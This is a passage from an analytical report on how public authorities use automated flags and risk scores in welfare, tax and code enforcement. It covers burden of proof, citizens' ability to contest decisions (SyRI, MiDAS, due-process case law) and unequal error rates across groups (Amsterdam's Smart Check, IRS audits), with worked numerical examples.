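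HMRC itself had identified a stronger argument for the exercise. The alternative was to ask all 6.9 million families to confirm their eligibility regularly, which would have troubled far more innocent people. That is a good reason to use travel data to choose which families to ask, but not to stop their payments before they can answer.

### What silence meant

The three programmes assigned the burden of proof differently, and the 2026 version of child benefit differs from the 2025 version as much as it does from the other programmes.

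| Programme | What the authority did first | What happened meanwhile | What silence meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Asked the recipient to explain old income | Benefits generally continued, but a debt could follow | The department raised a debt from averaged income |
| Brazilian rural credit | Put the property on a list for banks | The bank could not lend | No loan |
| Child benefit, 2025 | Stopped the payment and wrote to the claimant | The family went without | HMRC ended the award |
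| Child benefit, 2026 | Checked payroll records, then wrote | Payments continued for a month | HMRC suspended payments, then ended the award |

Robodebt was better than the first child benefit rollout in one respect, because the department questioned people before demanding money. The scheme still failed because the question was too hard to answer and the department treated a failure to answer as evidence of how much a person owed.

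The strength of silence as evidence depends on how often innocent people fail to reply. Suppose HMRC writes to 1,000 flagged families, of whom 400 have left Britain and 600 have not. If 90% of those who left and 5% of those who stayed fail to reply, 390 families are silent, and 360 of them, or 92%, have left. If a long form instead stops 25% of the families who stayed from replying, 150 of those families are silent, and only 71% of all silent families have left. At the 90% threshold used for a fine in the earlier examples, HMRC could act on silence in the first case but not in the second, although the travel data are the same in both.

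Robodebt's letters asked welfare recipients for payslips from years before. If 40% of honest recipients and 40% of dishonest ones couldn't find them, a missing payslip would not help the department identify who had been overpaid. In Brazil, someone who cleared land illegally can't produce a valid permit, so a missing permit is some evidence against him. That evidence is weaker the more lawful permits farmers or agencies have lost.

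An agency could measure how many people who don't reply are eligible by choosing 200 of their cases at random and finding out what happened by telephone, through a child's school or from an employer. HMRC made follow-up calls and sent texts during its cautious restart in 2026, mainly to help claimants and test its forms. A sample of the 9,300 cases from 2025 that were closed for lack of a reply would show how many involved eligible parents who never opened the letter.

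A continuing payment needs some point at which silence ends it, because otherwise anybody who had emigrated could keep a benefit by ignoring the agency's letters. That point should preferably come after reminders and a check of the government's own records, and the agency can restore the money if the family reappears. A debt for a year long past is different because nothing is still being paid, the evidence is older, and the person loses money she has already spent. If she does not reply, the agency can ask her employer or leave the debt unclaimed.

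HMRC may soon have to decide again who bears the burden of proof when evidence is inconclusive. Marks told the committee that he expected savings below the original estimate of about £350 million, and that HMRC was working with the Home Office on ways to make up some of the difference. One proposal is to look for absences over a longer period, with safeguards against investigating anyone twice for the same risk or for an absence that predates the award. HMRC would then find more people who really had left the UK, but it would also ask more people who still lived there to prove that they had returned from a trip several years earlier.

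## Contesting a flag or a penalty

A parent can prove that she came home from an old trip only if she knows which trip HMRC means, can still find evidence of her return, and can get it to an official who can close the case. Contestability covers every step from learning of a flag to having it reversed.

Authorities often offer explanations, transparency or internal review, which fall short of a chance to contest the decision. When an authority explains a decision, the citizen may still have no way to check whether it was right. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) gives the example of someone who learns that her risk score was 0.73 but can't verify it, see what would change it or produce evidence against it. Transparency means telling everybody how the system works in general. If Dallas published its supplier's code and error rates, Ty Williams would still need the photograph of his chimney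 to argue about the paint. An internal human reviewer may catch a mistake before it does any harm, but normally sees only the authority's own file. A French official has to judge from an aerial image whether a blue rectangle is a tarpaulin, which the owner already knows.

Stewart lists five ways a challenge can fail. The person may not know the reason for the decision, may know the reason but have no evidence to test it, may have evidence but nowhere to take it, may face a reviewer who follows no clear standard, or may win and find that nobody corrects the record. In enforcement, a fine or a stopped payment can also cause harm before the citizen has a chance to reply.

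### Notice in time

People can't contest a flag they don't know about. In December 2020, during the pandemic, California's unemployment agency hired a company called Pondera Solutions to check 10 million claims. Pondera's software flagged 1.1 million, and the agency stopped payment on all of them without notice or explanation, according to *The Shakedown State* (2022) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group. A team formed by the governor later found that at least 600,000 of the flagged claims, more than half, were legitimate.

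Notice can also come too late for an appeal. EPIC describes American families who received demands to repay benefits from a generation earlier, long after the time to appeal had passed. Some Illinois cases went back to 1988. In Michigan, the 30-day appeal period usually ran out before the accused had heard anything. An authority can avoid this by starting the appeal period when the person receives the letter, and by reopening the case of anyone whose letter went to an old address.

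### SyRI

The Netherlands used Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI, roughly "risk indication system") to combine government records and find possible fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. The system could flag people without ever telling them. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) traces it to a 2003 agreement between several public bodies to exchange data. The national data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on legislation, both objected that the proposed rules hardly limited the data SyRI could collect, but Parliament adopted the legislation without debate.

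In each project, the participating bodies first agreed on a risk model with the welfare ministry. These bodies could include the tax authority, the police and municipalities. They sent their records to a foundation called the Information Bureau, which replaced names and addresses with codes, merged the files and compared them with the model. The Bureau then restored the identities behind the suspicious cases and sent those files to the ministry, which looked for further connections. A risk notification meant a person was worth investigating.

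The government published only a few examples of what counted as a risk in SyRI. A bank balance that rose sharply within a year suggested concealed assets, as did having several garages and having owned several vehicles. An inheritance or a hobby of restoring old cars would produce the same patterns. The government kept the risk model, the algorithm and the ministry's method of analysis secret, even from Parliament and the court, because it feared fraudsters would learn to avoid them. The legislation didn't require anyone to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or produced a risk notification about them.

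Six organisations, including the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists and the trade union FNV, sued the state over the SyRI legislation, and in February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled it unlawful. Dutch judges may test an act of parliament against treaties but not against the constitution, so the court applied Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. It accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim and that the state may use new technology for it, but found that the legislation did not strike a "fair balance" between that aim and people's privacy.

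The court gave several reasons. The legislation allowed 17 broad categories of data and did not specify which facts could justify a finding of increased risk. People could not reasonably follow what happened to their own data. The state had not assessed each project's effect on privacy, and it had used SyRI only in poor neighbourhoods, which risked unintended bias against people with low incomes or an immigrant background. The court also agreed that a risk notification significantly affects a person, but left open whether SyRI took automated decisions within the meaning of the GDPR.

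The state did not appeal, and it stopped using SyRI, which had apparently never uncovered much fraud. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius think the ruling has few formal consequences for other systems, since a court might uphold a similar system if the government disclosed more about it. The judgment also gave nobody a way to contest a particular risk notification. The court ruled on the legislation as a whole, in a case brought by organisations, and an individual would have struggled even to show that SyRI had flagged her.

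### Reasons and records

Reasons are specific enough if the person can tell which fact would disprove them. "You failed to report income" could refer to any week of the year. "Your employer reported $640 for the week of 7 April and you reported nothing" tells a claimant which payslip to look for. Without that detail, she may use her only chance to reply to answer the wrong accusation. Gilman writes that the letters in which Michigan's agency demanded repayment didn't set out any factual basis. Dutch parents accused of childcare benefit fraud had to prove their innocence, but could not find out which evidence was missing from their applications.

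The reasons given for an automated decision can also be false. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When she asked how it had reached that result, the agency cited a trade secret and told her little more than that it had given certain data about her equal weight. The information she received indicated that her credit was very good, although the assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. A court ruled in 2019 that the agency had to give her a better explanation. The agency gave her no further information, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling.

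In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, established that people subject to automated decisions have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The main purpose of this right is to let them express their view and contest the decision. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If the explanation involves a trade secret, a judge or regulator can check material in private proceedings that the person may not see, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

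The right to contest an automated decision is less secure against a tax or benefits office than against a credit agency. The GDPR expressly guarantees it when the decision rests on a contract or on the person's consent. Public authorities usually rely on a national law instead, and the regulation requires only that this law contain "suitable measures" to protect the person. A recital in the regulation's non-binding preamble adds that the safeguards should in any case include an explanation and the chance to challenge the decision. A citizen's protection therefore depends largely on her country's own law.

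Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader in one respect, since it also covers decisions that people make based on a high-risk system's output. Anyone significantly harmed by such a decision may ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article gives them no right to see the underlying record or have the decision changed. It would probably not cover the French pool detector or Michigan's MiDAS, because the Act does not appear to treat either as high-risk AI.

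Citizens need to see the image or record behind a flag or penalty to test the reasons given for it. An owner who sees the photograph can point out that the blue rectangle is a tarpaulin, and a driver can point out that the number plate isn't his. Without that access, they can only deny the accusation, and an official has little reason to believe their denial over the database.

American claimants often can't get this far. Gilman reports that vendors claim their algorithms are trade secrets and put non-disclosure terms into their contracts with agencies. Freedom-of-information laws exempt trade secrets and often don't cover records held by private companies. Sometimes the agency has nothing to disclose, as when the District of Columbia's human services department was asked about its fraud detection software and had no documents on whether it was accurate. The researchers Robert Brauneis and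 Ellen Goodman sent 42 requests about predictive algorithms to governments in 23 states, and most of the governments didn't reply.

Agencies have better reason to keep some records secret than others. Publishing a list of risk indicators might help people avoid them, as the Dutch government feared. But an agency can give a claimant her own wage record, or a photograph of her house, without disclosing the vendor's code or methods. When a flag rests on a photograph or a mismatch between two files, these records are nearly all she needs to contest it. Gilman describes proposals that agencies require vendors to waive trade secrecy as a condition of purchase.

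A citizen who has seen the record must also be able to answer it fully. This is hard under a rule like Ireland's, which allows a farmer one reply and doesn't let him amend it.

### Correcting the source

Winning a challenge may not correct the mistake that caused the flag. Suppose a clerk has filed 100 building permits under old plot numbers, and the city compares its photographs with its permit register every year. If officials clear all 100 owners but don't correct the register, the same owners will receive new letters the next year, for a total of 500 false positives after five years.

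Correcting the record behind a flag is hard when a body other than the enforcing agency holds it. Brazilian farmers, for example, must dispute satellite data with the space institute, not with the ministry that lists them. The US Social Security Administration has used Accurint, a search tool from the data company LexisNexis, to look for property that benefit recipients own. A government audit found that 7% of the search results were false matches and 4.6% were accurate matches that affected eligibility. LexisNexis said that these searches did not have to meet the accuracy rules for credit reports. According to Gilman, the agency then relied on that position to deny claimants the chance to contest its findings.

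A right to correct personal data would not resolve every wrongful flag. Twenty American states have privacy laws that generally let people correct data about themselves, but these laws typically exempt government agencies. Correction also doesn't help when the data is accurate but the software misuses it, for example by averaging a claimant's correct wage figure over weeks when she was unemployed.

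### While the challenge is pending

If a penalty applies while a person is still challenging it, winning may come too late. American courts have mostly treated the timing of penalties as a question of due process, the constitutional rule that government must act fairly before it takes away a person's liberty or property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that the state must give welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their benefits. Recipients were entitled to timely notice with reasons, the chance to present evidence in person and confront witnesses, a lawyer if they hired one, and an impartial decision-maker who relied only on the law and the evidence at the hearing and explained the result.

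Courts now use the test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatrist, and wrote that he no longer appeared to be disabled. He disputed this by letter, but his benefits stopped. He argued that he should have had a hearing first, as in *Goldberg*.

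The Court decided the case by weighing three factors:

1. What the person stands to lose.
2. How likely the existing procedure is to make a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help.
3. What the safeguard would cost the government, including the administrative burden.

The Court attached no numbers to these factors, but they can be read as a calculation. Let L be the harm of a wrong termination, d the reduction in the risk of one, and C the cost of the safeguard per case. The safeguard is worth having when d × L > C. Suppose a wrong termination does 3,000 of harm and a hearing costs 400. If the hearing cuts the risk from 20% to 5%, the expected saving is 450, so the hearing is worthwhile. If it cuts the risk from 4% to 1%, the expected saving is only 90, so it is not.

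The Court ruled against Eldridge. It reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need, and that the decision usually relied on reports by doctors who had examined the person. Claimants could have a representative inspect the file and could reply in writing before the benefits stopped, and they received back payments if they later won. The Court acknowledged that a final decision took more than a year. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, noted that Eldridge's family had reportedly lost its home and furniture after the payments ended.

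By the same reasoning, an automated system whose flags are mostly wrong would need stronger safeguards. The Court wrote that procedures should reflect the risk of error in typical cases, and in HMRC's 2025 child benefit exercise about 61% of the decided flags were false positives. A safeguard can be simpler than a full hearing. HMRC now sends a letter before stopping a payment, which costs so little that even a modest reduction in mistakes justifies it.

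Due process gives weaker protection against old debts. In 2023 a federal appeals court dismissed the remaining claims against Michigan officials over MiDAS. The court found the program deeply imperfect but held that the officials had not violated a clearly established right, because the fraud findings concerned collecting past payments rather than ending current benefits. A separate lawsuit by people who had to repay Michigan before it had decided their appeals led to a $55 million settlement.

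### A decision-maker who can reverse

If the person who hears the challenge can't change the result, a hearing only adds to the citizen's burden. The judges who heard Michigan's unemployment appeals could overturn a finding, and one of them wrote that the agency's evidence "would be laughable, were it not such a serious matter". The agency kept the software running. Its managers complained repeatedly about critical judges to a senior official of the hearings system, who then pressured the judges, according to press reports that Gilman cites.

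An independent judge normally decides one case at a time. If an appeal reveals that the software averaged a claimant's wages, everyone else whose wages it averaged has the same defence, but most of them don't know it. The Australian department went on averaging other people's incomes after losing several such appeals. To correct similar cases, an agency would have to record which rule produced each flag. Whenever an appeal against a rule succeeded, the agency would then have to find and reopen every case flagged under that rule, without waiting for more appeals.

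The legal scholar Danielle Citron proposed changes of this kind in 2008 under the name "technological due process". She wanted automated systems to record the facts and rules behind each decision, agencies to release their source code, and hearing officers to learn how software goes wrong so that they would not defer to it. Aziz Huq, another legal scholar, doubts that individual hearings can correct such faults, because an officer looking at one file is unlikely to notice a fault in the training data and could not repair it. He prefers better design in advance and lawsuits that challenge whole systems. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban answer that people have a right to contest decisions about themselves, for the sake of dignity as well as accuracy. Gilman finds their picture of hearings too optimistic but wants both kinds of protection.

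Huq is right that Michigan corrected most of its errors through a mass review rather than hearings. But in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands, the public learned that software was behind the accusations only after many individuals had gone to lawyers, politicians and journalists. Lawsuits over whole systems are also slow and can leave them in place. One class action over MiDAS took more than ten years to produce a $20 million settlement. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the care hours of people with disabilities by an average of 43%. The state's supreme court blocked it because officials had not consulted the public properly. The state then adopted the same algorithm through an emergency rule, which the court upheld.

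### Evidence or explanation

Stewart argues that reformers have concentrated on explanations when citizens need evidence. To support this, he collected 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025 in which an algorithm played a material part in a decision that somebody then challenged. He found them by searching legal databases, reading American regulators' enforcement actions, and following up on academic surveys, journalism and advocacy groups' lists. The cases come from 19 countries and concern employment, credit and insurance, housing, health care, criminal justice, government benefits and online platforms.

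He coded each case himself. He counted a challenge as successful if it led to a judgment, an injunction, a regulator's formal finding or a settlement of at least $50,000. He coded access to evidence as full if challengers obtained the inputs, the outputs and either the system's logic or comparable cases, and as partial if they had only outputs or could infer a pattern.

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Ongoing |
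|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Among resolved cases, 93% of challenges with some evidence succeeded, compared with 9% of those without. The quality of the explanation made almost no difference, since 92% to 94% of challenges with evidence succeeded whether the explanation was detailed, vague or absent. All four challengers who received detailed explanations but no evidence lost. Six cases against online platforms failed despite full access to evidence, which Stewart attributes to an American law that shields platforms from liability.

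These percentages can't show that access to evidence causes success, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and they may be more likely to obtain evidence in strong cases, which are also more likely to win. Suppose access to evidence has no effect on the outcome, and 100 strong cases each have a 90% chance of success while 100 weak ones each have a 10% chance. If lawyers obtain evidence in 90 of the strong cases and 10 of the weak ones, on average 82 of the 100 cases with evidence will succeed, compared with 18 of the 100 without.

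His methods of gathering and coding cases probably widen the gap further. From the regulators he took consent decrees, formal findings and settlements above $50,000, most or all of which are successes by his definition. Without the 34 resolved cases that government agencies brought, challengers with evidence still succeeded in 67 of 74 cases, so the agency cases don't explain the result. But journalists and advocacy groups also tend to record victories. In borderline cases he counted access as partial if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which is close to having a good case. The 9% is based on only 11 resolved cases, or 13 in another of his tables. When he recoded 50 cases two weeks later, he coded the evidence the same way in 94% of them, which tests his consistency but not his judgment.

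His case for access doesn't depend on the percentages, because when a challenge fails because the claimant could not see the record, nobody learns whether the decision was right. He therefore proposes letting people submit altered versions of their own data to see whether the result changes. In his example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42, below the threshold of 0.60. She changes her graduation date to one 20 years later, which makes her look younger, and scores 0.71. The employer must then justify the difference.

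Letting people change the inputs and see the new result would help much more with risk scores than with flags based on a photograph, where it would add little because the photograph itself is the evidence. A benefit claimant who scored 95% because she had changed jobs and moved house could remove the move and see the score fall, which would give her grounds to argue that nothing she had reported was wrong. Dishonest claimants might also learn what to hide. Stewart would limit each person to 50 tests and, for fraud detection, allow them only through intermediaries such as licensed representatives.

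### Few appeals, many errors

Successful appeals can be rare because few people appeal, but agencies often treat their rarity as a sign that they make few mistakes. Suppose a city sends 10,000 notices, of which 1,000 are wrong. If 5% of the people who receive a wrong notice appeal and 80% of those succeed, the city cancels 40 notices and the other 960 stand. The city could truthfully report that appeals had overturned 0.4% of its notices, although 10% were wrong.

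The success rate of appeals is no better as a measure of the error rate. If 100 of the 9,000 people who had broken a rule also appealed, and all lost, then 40 of 150 appeals succeeded. That is 27%, nearly three times the true error rate of 10%. To estimate the number of wrong notices from successful appeals, the city would need to know how often wrongly accused people appeal and how often they win. If 5% appeal and 80% of those win, 40 reversals imply 1,000 wrong notices, but if 20% appeal, the same 40 imply only 250.

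Michigan's review is unusually direct evidence that penalties can be wrong even when nobody appeals them. The agency reversed about 70% of the fraud penalties it reviewed, none of which had been appealed. Gilman cites figures showing that an average of 44.8% of people accused of food stamp fraud across the United States waive their right to a hearing, and 67% do in Colorado. Some of them had presumably committed fraud, but many had no lawyer, and we cannot tell from the waiver rate how many were guilty and how many gave up.

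Innocent people may find it cheaper to pay than to contest a penalty. British councils typically halve a parking penalty if the driver pays within 14 days. Suppose contesting a £70 penalty means losing the discount, and an innocent driver has an 80% chance of winning. Contesting would cost him £14 on average and paying at once would cost £35, so paying is cheaper if he values the time an appeal takes at more than £21. A council can remove much of this pressure by keeping the discount open until it has answered the challenge.

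The city could measure its mistakes by checking a random sample of the notices that nobody appealed. In the example, 950 of the 9,850 unappealed notices were wrong, or about 9.6%. A careful check of 400 unappealed notices would normally give a figure between 7% and 13%, far closer to the truth than 0.4% or 27%.

### Swamped agencies and deliberate delay

Officials can reasonably object that easy appeals will attract many people who have no case and overload the office, which will then serve innocent people badly too. Stewart replies that people seldom use such rights. American consumers file about 8 million disputes a year about their credit records, or about 4 for every 100 of the 200 million people with active credit, and each dispute costs roughly $5–10 to handle. Under the GDPR, two to five people in 1,000 ask to see their data each year.

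This reply is weaker than it looks because a low dispute rate may mean that disputing is hard. Gilman notes that errors in American credit reports remain widespread despite the right to dispute them. People may also contest a fine more readily than an entry in a credit file. A safer approach is to assume that many people would use easy appeals and ask whether they would still be worth the cost.

Suppose the city in the example makes appealing so easy that 60% of the 1,000 wrongly accused people do it, along with 10% of the other 9,000. It would receive 1,500 appeals instead of 150. If each takes half an hour, the extra work is 675 hours, a little under half a year's work for one employee. If 80% of the wrongly accused people who appeal still win, the city would cancel 480 wrong notices instead of 40, so each additional correction would take about an hour and a half of staff time. Putting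 the photograph in the first letter would reduce the work, since people who can see the overgrown lawn have less reason to dispute the notice.

If that is still too much work, the city can send fewer notices, starting with the clearest cases. An agency that makes appeals difficult may still have a backlog, because confused people call for help. Michigan's agency left more than 90% of the calls to its help line unanswered.

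Whether violators gain by delay depends on what the authority suspends during an appeal. Postponing a £200 fine for six months saves about £5 at 5% interest, which is hardly worth the trouble of appealing. Six more months of child benefit for one child is worth about £700, and someone who had emigrated might well appeal just to collect it, since HMRC would struggle to recover the money from abroad. If HMRC decided such appeals within four weeks, the gain would be about £108.

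An owner adding an illegal floor to a building could gain much more, because he might finish it and move tenants in before the appeal ended. The authority can prevent this by suspending the demolition order during the appeal but keeping a stop-work order in force. If the floor turns out to be lawful, the owner keeps it and has lost some months of building time.

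## Unequal error between groups of citizens

An authority can give everyone the same right to appeal and still make more mistakes about some groups than others. Suppose a benefits office compares claimants born in the country with claimants born abroad. Their false positive rates differ if the office flags 5% of honest claimants in one group and 20% in the other. Precision differs if 90% of flags are right in one group and only 50% in the other. The system is calibrated for only one group if a score of 80% means an 80% chance that a claim is wrong in that group but a 50% chance in the other.

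The authority can also check a larger share of one group than of another. With a false positive rate of 5%, someone it checks every year will be wrongly flagged about once in 20 years, and someone it checks every ten years about once in 200 years, even though the software is equally accurate for both.

### Equal calibration, unequal errors

An office can't always remove all these differences at once, even with a well-made score. In this invented example, two groups have 1,000 claims each, the score is perfectly calibrated in both, and the office investigates every claim scored at 60%.

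| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims scored at 10% | 900 | 600 |
| Claims scored at 60%, all flagged | 100 | 400 |
| Incorrect claims | 150 | 300 |
| Wrong flags | 40 | 160 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| Share of incorrect claims missed | 60% | 20% |
| Share of correct claims flagged | 4.7% | 22.9% |

An honest claimant in group B is almost five times as likely to face an investigation as one in group A, although a score of 60% means the same thing in both groups. The cause is the base rate, which is 15% in group A and 30% in group B. Rearranging the earlier formula for precision gives the general relation, where f is the false positive rate, b the base rate and m the share of violations missed:

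f = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − m)

If a system has the same precision for two groups and misses the same share of violations in each, but the groups have different base rates, its false positive rates for them must differ unless it produces no false positives. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017, during a dispute over software that American courts used to predict reoffending.

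If each type of error does the same harm in both groups, the cost formula gives one threshold for everybody, and the office has to accept the gap in false positive rates. To bring group B's rate down to 4.7%, it could investigate only 82 of the 400 flagged claims there. It would then find about 49 incorrect claims instead of 240, and would leave 318 people alone while investigating everyone in group A with the same score. It could instead raise group A's rate to 22.9% by investigating 171 more claims scored at 10%, but 154 of those claims would come from honest people, and nobody in group B would benefit.

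### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most authorities to avoid unequal errors. According to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative journalists at Lighthouse Reports, Rotterdam had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam brought in academics and consultants, and it consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The city also gave the journalists its code and ran their tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing.

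The model, called Smart Check, was meant to replace the first screening of welfare applications, in which staff choose which applications to send to an investigator. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. Smart Check calculated a score from 15 features, none of which referred explicitly to gender or ethnic background, and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. The city wanted to investigate fewer applications and find a real problem in a higher share of those it investigated.

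As its test of fairness, the city chose the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants depended heavily on this choice:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
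| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of blameless applicants flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

By precision, the model treated Dutch applicants worse, since a larger share of their flags were wrong. The city instead measured the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, which was about 30% higher for non-Dutch applicants. This understated the extra risk to blameless non-Dutch applicants, whose false positive rate was 70% higher than that of Dutch applicants. The two measures differ because only about 40% of non-Dutch applicants were blameless in this data, against 53% of Dutch applicants.

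The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. Besides the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Overall, it was more biased against vulnerable groups than the existing process. Caseworkers had wrongly investigated women more often than men, but non-Dutch applicants apparently less often than Dutch ones.

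To correct this, the city reweighted the past applications used in training. Among those that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to applications from people with Western nationalities and less to the others, and it did the reverse among those that had not. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of both groups. But the gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The City of Amsterdam stated in the Dutch register of government algorithms that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

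From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on every incoming application, with real consequences for applicants. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It led to more investigations, and investigators found problems in about the same share of cases as before. The city shelved the project in late November 2023.

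The excess investigations arose because more than half the cases in the training data were labeled "investigation worthy", while the old process had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. If the true share of such cases fell from 50% to 7%, Elkan's correction for a changed base rate would turn a score of 0.56 into a probability of about 9%. A higher threshold could have fixed the excess. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. The weights had corrected a difference between groups in the old data, but the new applicants may have differed from the people in that data.

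During the pilot, Smart Check replaced the caseworkers, so nobody could compare the two on the same applicants. If the city had left a random half of the applications with caseworkers, it could have learned whether Smart Check was worse than they were or only worse than its own targets. The city also couldn't fully reproduce its earlier results for the journalists, so small differences between the stages deserve little weight.

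The relation above rules out complete equality when base rates differ, but a model that makes many avoidable mistakes can still improve for both groups on every measure at once. The analysis's conclusion that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another is therefore too strong.

### Race and American tax audits

The best-documented case of unequal exposure is auditing by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. It estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although the IRS doesn't record race and selects most of the relevant returns automatically.

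The researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. They used Bayes' rule to combine how common a name is in each racial group with the racial makeup of the area. The calculation treats first name, surname and neighbourhood as independent among people of the same race. That is probably false, because relatives often live near each other, but other methods gave similar results.

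The researchers then estimated the audit gap in two ways. The first counted a taxpayer with a 70% probability of being Black as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. This understates the gap. For example, if 100 people each have a 50% probability, and the IRS audits four of the 50 who are Black and one of the 50 who are not, the method splits the five audits evenly and finds no difference. The second fitted a straight line relating audits to the probability of being Black. This overstates the gap, because a name or neighbourhood that suggests a person is Black may also be associated with low income, which itself affects audits.

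The true gap should therefore lie between the two estimates, 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points. Elzayn and colleagues checked this reasoning on about 2.5 million taxpayers matched to North Carolina's voter records, where people state their own race, and found that the errors ran in the expected directions.

#### What the IRS chose to look for

Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to working people on low and middle incomes. The IRS audited Black claimants at a higher rate than other claimants with similar amounts of underreported tax. To find out why, the researchers used nearly 72,000 audits from 2010 to 2014 that the IRS had chosen at random rather than on suspicion. They simulated several ways of choosing 1.45% of EITC claimants for audit, which was the actual audit rate.

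| How the audits are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underreporting of any tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underreporting of any tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The IRS chose returns to audit in a way that resembles selection by overclaimed credits, which was the aim of its main program for EITC audits. Credits for children depend on where a child lives and who is related to whom. Audits found a wrongly claimed dependant on an estimated 27% of returns by Black claimants and 16% of returns by other claimants. One likely reason is that marriage rates are lower among Black Americans, and unmarried partners often can't claim a child they help to support. However, the largest sums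 of unpaid tax came from business owners who hid enough income to appear eligible for the credit, and these owners were disproportionately not Black.

Prediction errors widened the gap further. Black claimants' audit rate was 1.96 percentage points higher than other claimants', but the difference was only 1.08 points when the simulation selected the largest actual overclaims. The IRS checks who a child's parents are using birth certificates, which were substantially more likely to lack the father's details when the taxpayer was Black. Elzayn and colleagues found no evidence that the choice between predicting the amount of an overclaim and predicting the probability of one caused the gap.

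About 89% of the returns chosen by predicted credit overclaims had some underreporting, compared with 90% of those chosen by predicted underreporting of any tax. Because the two methods were almost equally good at avoiding taxpayers who had not underreported, comparing their precision would not have revealed that they selected very different people for audit.

The IRS had a practical reason for its choice, because auditing an EITC return with substantial business income cost about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. But the more expensive audits also found far more money, and the researchers calculated that the gain would greatly exceed the extra cost. Switching entirely to these audits would reverse the racial gap, with the IRS auditing other claimants at almost four times the rate of Black claimants. It would also require more experienced auditors, so the agency would probably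 have to conduct fewer EITC audits at first.

#### What has changed since

The IRS commissioner acknowledged the disparity in May 2023. The agency then changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and began piloting two other ways of selecting cases. According to *Commissioner Werfel letter on audit disparity issues*, tests suggested that the scoring change would reduce the gap while increasing the money found per audit. In September 2024 the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee (2024), an advisory group, called the changes promising but couldn't tell from the available data whether they would close the gap.

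The IRS also audited fewer EITC claims in the 2024 financial year and moved staff to other work. Its inspector general, TIGTA, reported in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) that the agency still had no results from its efforts, and recommended that it define how it would measure success. The choice of measure matters. If the IRS halved its EITC audits without changing how it chose them, the gap in audit rates would shrink from 3.00% versus 1.04% to 1.50% versus 0.52%, but a Black claimant would still be 2.9 times as likely to be audited.

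### Where the Dallas flags fall

Flags in Dallas cluster in the city's poorer south, and Grace L. reported that most early citations were there too. Residents told reporters that stricter enforcement threatened the Bottom, a historic Black neighbourhood, and city officials denied that this was the intention, according to Jalopnik's *Dallas Installed AI Cameras On Its Garbage Trucks That Photograph Every House*.

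A map of flags can't show whether the software makes more mistakes in one part of a city than in another. Suppose each half of a city has 100,000 homes, and 4% in the north and 12% in the south break the code. Software that finds 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of lawful homes would flag 5,520 homes in the north and 12,560 in the south. About 14% of the southern flags would be wrong, compared with 35% in the north. But the map would look the same if 4% of homes in both halves broke the code and the software wrongly flagged 9.3% of lawful southern homes. About 71% of the southern flags would then be wrong.

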